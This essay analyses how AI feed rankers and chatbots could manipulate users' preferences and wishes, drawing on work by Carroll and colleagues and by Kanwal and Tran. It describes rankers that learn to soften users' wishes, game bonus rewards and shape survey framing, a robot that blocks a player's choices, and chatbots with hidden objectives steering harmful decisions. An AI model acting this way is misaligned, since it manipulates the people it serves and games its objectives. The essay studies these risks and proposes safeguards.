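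Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a way to decide whose judgement counts. The fixes described earlier for ordinary preference shift fall under the initial and natural-shifts notions.

| Notion | Who judges | Best policy for Bob | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is in each session | Show him conspiracies | Changing him pays |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | Show him conspiracies | Changing him pays even sooner |
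| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone, if he started as his natural self | Lock-in, if he didn't |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Bob in each session, but the system must not alter how he develops | Leave him alone | Rules out helpful influence too |
| Myopic | Bob now, for one session only | Leave him alone, if he is his natural self | Still serves clickbait |
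| Privileged | One version of Bob, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either tend to cause bad influence or are too cautious to be much use. They designed small examples to make each notion fail, so the results show that the failures are possible but not how often they would happen in a real feed.

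Diana is scrolling on the couch, tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she rates nudges at +100, including those she gets while tired. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracies, but no rule that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently. Similarly, Marta's records could be identical whether she outgrew a wish or the feed wore it down.

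Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their model gives Bob no direct way to object to the change itself. They suggest that a reward function could score moves from one cognitive state to another, which would let Marta rate losing her taste for outrage. But the wish behind that rating would be part of her cognitive state, which the system can change.

### The same incentive one level up

In a hypothetical case, a ranker scores each session by combining Marta's enjoyment with how well the feed fits her wishes at the time. She wishes she enjoyed outrage less, so the ranker has to hold back the clips she enjoys most, and each session scores 0.8. It could instead fill one session with posts that make her wish look silly, such as a comedian mocking people who feel guilty about their phones. She finds this tiresome, and the session scores 0.2. But she then stops minding the clips, so the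 ranker can show her as many as she enjoys without going against her wishes, and every later session scores 1.2.

| Sessions | Total if the ranker honours the wish | Total if it softens the wish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 40.0 | 59.0 |

From the third session on, the ranker does better by softening Marta's wish. It has followed its instructions throughout, since it serves whatever wishes she has at the time.

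Assuming that softening takes one session is optimistic, but the result doesn't depend on it. If softening took ten sessions at 0.2 each, it would still be ahead from the 26th session. If a single attempt had a one in ten chance of working, softening would be ahead on average from the 17th. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple models with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

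A ranker that considers only the next session would honour Marta's wish, because that session scores 0.8 and the softening one scores 0.2. This protects her only as long as softening is unpleasant. If the comedian were very funny and the softening session scored 0.9, the same ranker would choose it. Planning ahead can also prevent harm. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses trust later. Carroll and colleagues find no planning horizon that removes every incentive to influence people.

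The platform could add a bonus of 0.5 for each session that honours a recorded wish. Honouring Marta's wish would then score 1.3, and the ranker would never score higher by softening it. But the ranker would also score higher by giving people wishes that are easy to honour. For example, it could persuade a man who is happy with his cooking videos that he ought to like them less, then collect the bonus for showing him slightly fewer.

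This could happen without any planning by the ranker. Companies routinely test two versions of a product on different users and keep the one with the better results. If one version of a feed happened to weaken wishes that were hard to satisfy, its satisfaction scores would rise and the company would keep it, perhaps without anyone knowing why.

### How a feed could soften a wish

The simplest way for a ranker to shape Marta's wish is to show her many cheerful people who love outrage clips and hardly anyone who gave them up. Her own choices may matter too. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran's *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Wishes about tastes are often weak, so an evening of choosing outrage clips might slightly weaken Marta's wish, even if the ranker wasn't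 designed to do that.

The wording of the questions and the choice of topics can also shape the wishes people report. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people for their preferences is itself an intervention. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they read about survival rates but not when they read about the equivalent death rates. Answers also change with the order of questions and with whether people have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A platform could ask Marta "Would you like to enjoy these clips less?" or "Are you happy to keep enjoying the videos you love?" If 30% of a million users reported a wish for less outrage under the first wording and 20% under the second, switching to the second would remove 100,000 recorded wishes without changing anybody's mind. If the menu covered outrage and sport but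 not gossip, the platform would record no wishes about gossip.

Menus can also change the preferences themselves. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a person play the cooking game Overcooked. The person prefers delivering finished dishes to putting onions in pots, but comes to like whichever task she does more of. Each dish needs three onions, so someone who likes handling onions is easier to please. A robot that maximises her enjoyment can therefore do better by blocking the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions. Similarly, if a feed seldom offered Marta a good city report, she might reasonably conclude that reports are dull and stop wishing to enjoy them.

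The subtlest way to shape people's wishes is to explain their tastes to them. In *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (Yun and Lim, 2025), 12 people designed their own music recommenders using customised versions of ChatGPT and kept diaries for three weeks. Explanations of why they might like a song helped several participants put their tastes into words and give the system better feedback. But one found the reasons so convincing that she could only think, "Ah, so this must be my taste." Another said a suggestion in a genre she wasn't interested in might feel "made just for me", which would make it harder to judge objectively.

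This small study of people in their twenties is about tastes, not wishes. It matters here because Ashton and Franklin and Brown both want recommenders to tell people which tastes the systems have inferred. If a platform told Marta that she watches outrage clips because she has a strong sense of justice, she might accept this flattering explanation, which might even be true, and stop wishing to change. Yun and Lim suggest leaving some explanations ambiguous so that people have to interpret them. For a question about wishes, a simpler precaution would be to show Marta the clips she watched and let her decide why she watched them.

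### What experiments have measured

A limited search of recent papers found no experiment in which a feed or chatbot changed what people wish to be like. The closest experiments measured something else.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests whether an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics can protect people from them, and measures influence by shifts in belief. It also describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the chatbots weren't told which tactics to use. If a chatbot can do that, it could plausibly influence someone's weak wish about their own tastes. But a person can make a bad decision under pressure and still have the same wishes afterwards. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, takes the drug while still wishing he didn't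 want it.

The emotional effects of feeds are a little better documented. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing which posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed, although nobody tried to persuade them of anything. They also cite a study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither result is about what people want to want.

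Two studies of AI "selves" come closer to measuring wishes. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), some participants in an exercise programme watched AI-generated videos of themselves. The questionnaire asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I wish I could be more like this AI-generated avatar". Agreement could mean that the avatar gave someone a new wish or that it matched a wish they already had. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask people what they wished to be like before and after they saw the avatar, and ask a comparison group at the same times.

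*AI Twin* (2026) gave English learners an AI copy of themselves that spoke more fluently and confidently than they did, and reports that it helped motivate them. The learners presumably already wanted to be fluent. The paper suggests letting users choose which of their qualities the copy amplifies, and that choice would matter far more for a feed. A platform that showed Marta a "better" version of herself would have to decide whether that meant calmer, better informed or simply at ease with her clips, and she might adopt its choice as her own ideal.

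### Keeping the first wish, or asking again

The simplest defence is to score the ranker by the wish Marta recorded at the start. In the invented case, suppose a feed full of clips scores only 0.3 by that wish. Softening the wish would then earn the ranker 0.2 once and 0.3 a session afterwards, compared with 0.8 a session for honouring it, so the ranker would have no incentive to soften it.

The drawback is that the ranker will go on hiding the clips even if Marta later decides, for good reasons, that her wish was priggish. It may also be rewarded for changing her back, because a Marta who misses her clips will skip the reports and lower the scores. This would be the worst arrangement for the man who is ashamed of enjoying videos by gay couples, because the ranker would score better if he stayed ashamed. The platform may also have influenced Marta's first wish, since she had presumably used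 the feed for some time before anyone asked her.

Asking again every few months would keep users from being locked into their earlier wishes, but it would also remove the protection those wishes gave against the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues note that relearning preferences periodically need not help, because someone the system has already changed may ask to stay as he is. Conspiracy Bob would ask for more conspiracies, and the platform could tell that his wish had changed but not why.

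A delay before each new wish takes effect would not deter a ranker that plans far enough ahead. Suppose the ranker has to serve Marta's old wish for another 30 sessions after she drops it, and these sessions still score 0.8. Softening would then give the ranker a higher total score from the 33rd session instead of the third. That would deter a ranker that plans a month ahead at one session a day, but not one that plans a year ahead.

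The platform could make better use of the second question by showing Marta her earlier answer next to the new one, with a summary of what her feed contained in between: "In January you wanted to enjoy these clips less. Since then, we have shown you 40 posts that make fun of people who feel guilty about their phones. Has your view changed?" She might laugh and say yes, or get annoyed and restore the wish. This works only if the user can still see the influence as a problem, and Bob would probably thank the system for it.

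### Asking elsewhere and comparing users

An independent body, such as a university or a regulator, could ask the questions instead. It would publish the wording, offer everyone the same options and contact people at times the platform didn't choose. This would stop a platform from getting convenient answers by rewriting the question. But it wouldn't undo the feed's effects on Marta, which would still influence her answers.

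If the platform trains the ranker to improve the outside answers, it again rewards the ranker for showing any post that makes people report more convenient wishes. Using the answers only to check the ranker, and never to train it, would be safer, though managers who see a bad result could still adjust the feed until the next one looks better.

To tell whether a feed is changing people's wishes, we need to know how those wishes would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences people if it makes their probabilities of moving between cognitive states differ from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. A platform could randomly assign some users to a feed that the ranker doesn't control and have the independent body survey both groups. Suppose that 1,000 people in each group wish they enjoyed outrage less, and that after six months 40% of those with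 the ranked feed have dropped the wish, compared with 25% of those without it. The ranker would then have raised the share who dropped the wish by 15 percentage points, and about five in eight of the people who dropped it with the ranked feed would probably have done so anyway.

This is the most convincing evidence a platform could produce, but it would not show whether Marta is one of the five or one of the other three. A difference between the groups may not be a sign of harm either. People might have changed their minds for good reasons, for example after the ranked feed showed them a good documentary on why anger at injustice is healthy. The measured difference could also understate the feed's effect, because users in the comparison group have friends with the ranked feed who pass on clips and attitudes.

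It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a feed, since even random selections shifted tastes in the simulations described earlier. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as doing nothing and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A fair test would use two or three comparison feeds and report the results for each.

### Putting limits on influence

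Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences, and they propose limits on how. A system would still try to improve people's well-being, as far as it can estimate that, but only through policies that meet certain conditions. One condition, discussed earlier, limits conflict between a person's levels of preference. The two most relevant here are bounded influence and reflective endorsement.

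Bounded influence compares a person's expected preferences under the ranker with her expected preferences under some baseline. In simplified notation:

Gap at time t = distance between (average θₜ with the ranker) and (average θₜ with the baseline)

Sum of the gaps over all t ≤ B, and gap at time t ≤ δ for every t

Somebody has to choose B and δ. Suppose Marta's wish has a strength of −1 and would stay there under the baseline, while the ranked feed softens it by 0.02 a session. If δ is 0.1, the softening has to stop after five sessions, with the wish at −0.9. The formula limits how far her wish can end up from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change. The formula protects her better, because a speed limit of 0.1 a session would have let the softening continue until the wish was gone.

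B works less well, because the gaps add up even when nothing further changes. If B is 2, a single lasting shift of 0.1 uses it up in 20 sessions, so over a long enough period the rule would forbid any lasting change, including the ones Marta has asked for. Averaging causes a different problem. If a feed drove half its users to a strength of −1 and the other half to 0, when the baseline would have left everyone at −0.5, the formula applied to the whole population would give an influence of zero.

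The outcome again depends mostly on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline should depend on context, so a teaching system, for instance, might be compared with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination, because some influence may be needed. If the baseline for the ashamed man reproduced his family's views, any relief from those views would count as influence to be limited.

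Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end of the period, doesn't regret what happened. This test would catch a feed that changed Marta in ways she came to resent, but not one that softened her wish, because by then she wouldn't mind, just as conspiracy Bob doesn't. Kanwal and Tran mention that a system could require endorsement over a stretch of time instead of at a single date. If Marta had to approve in January, March and June, a softening would fail the test unless she had already been content with it in January, but so would many changes of mind that she was right to make.

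The endorsement condition rules out changes that people regret, and the bound limits changes that they can no longer regret. A third condition, epistemic integrity, requires that the system not worsen people's factual errors when those errors affect their preferences. It would forbid telling Marta falsely that most of her neighbours love the clips, but it wouldn't forbid the comedian, who makes no factual claims.

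Kanwal and Tran call these conditions "meta-preferences" and credit the term to Franklin and colleagues, who use it for second-order preferences. Kanwal and Tran use it for constraints on the system that no user has to hold or report, so Marta's wish to enjoy outrage less would not be one. These constraints are harder for a ranker to weaken because they are not in anyone's mind. For the same reason, they are not Marta's own view of how she should change, and designers who set B and δ would be deciding that for her.

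Marta could set some limits herself by stating preferences about how her tastes change. She might accept being persuaded by argument but want the platform to tell her whenever its records show her wishes changing. That instruction would be useful, especially if she gave it early and could see that the platform followed it. But the ranker could weaken it just as easily as the wish it protects, so someone other than the ranker would have to keep a copy.

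### Who writes the questions, and who earns from the answers

Kanwal and Tran distinguish an algorithm's behavior from the structure of the interaction, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. The algorithm learns its behavior, but designers and institutions decide the structure. So a questionnaire could change people's wishes even if the ranker that uses their answers has no incentive to do so. The people who write the questionnaire usually work for the company that earns money from the feed.

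That company does not profit equally from all wishes. Honouring Marta's might well reduce the time people spend on the app, as Meta's partly chronological feeds did, but other wishes would bring in money. Someone who wishes she enjoyed running will look at running videos, and perhaps at advertisements for shoes, so a platform has a reason to encourage that wish and even to keep it unfulfilled. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one version of this risk "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves people's preferences in a commercially or politically valuable direction, then appears to serve those people when it acts on the result. Carroll and colleagues add that the difficulties they describe arise even for a system designed purely for users' welfare, so commercial pressure can only add to the concern.

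Marta might instead use a ranker that the platform doesn't own. Yun and Lim suggest that people who design their own recommenders could exclude marketing and include goals that commercial systems overlook. This would keep the platform's interest in her viewing time out of the ranking. But the study's participants built these recommenders on ChatGPT, and one of them accepted the system's account of her own taste. The words would come from another company's model, and that company's interests might be less obvious.

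An independent body could measure whether the ranked feed shifts people's wishes in the platform's favour without having to prove the company's motives, which is hard, or decide which tastes Marta ought to have. It could sort recorded wishes into those that would reduce viewing if the platform honoured them and those that would increase it. Both kinds will fade to some extent. If the first kind fades faster than the second among people using the ranked feed, but not in the comparison group, something about that feed is moving people in the direction that earns the platform money.
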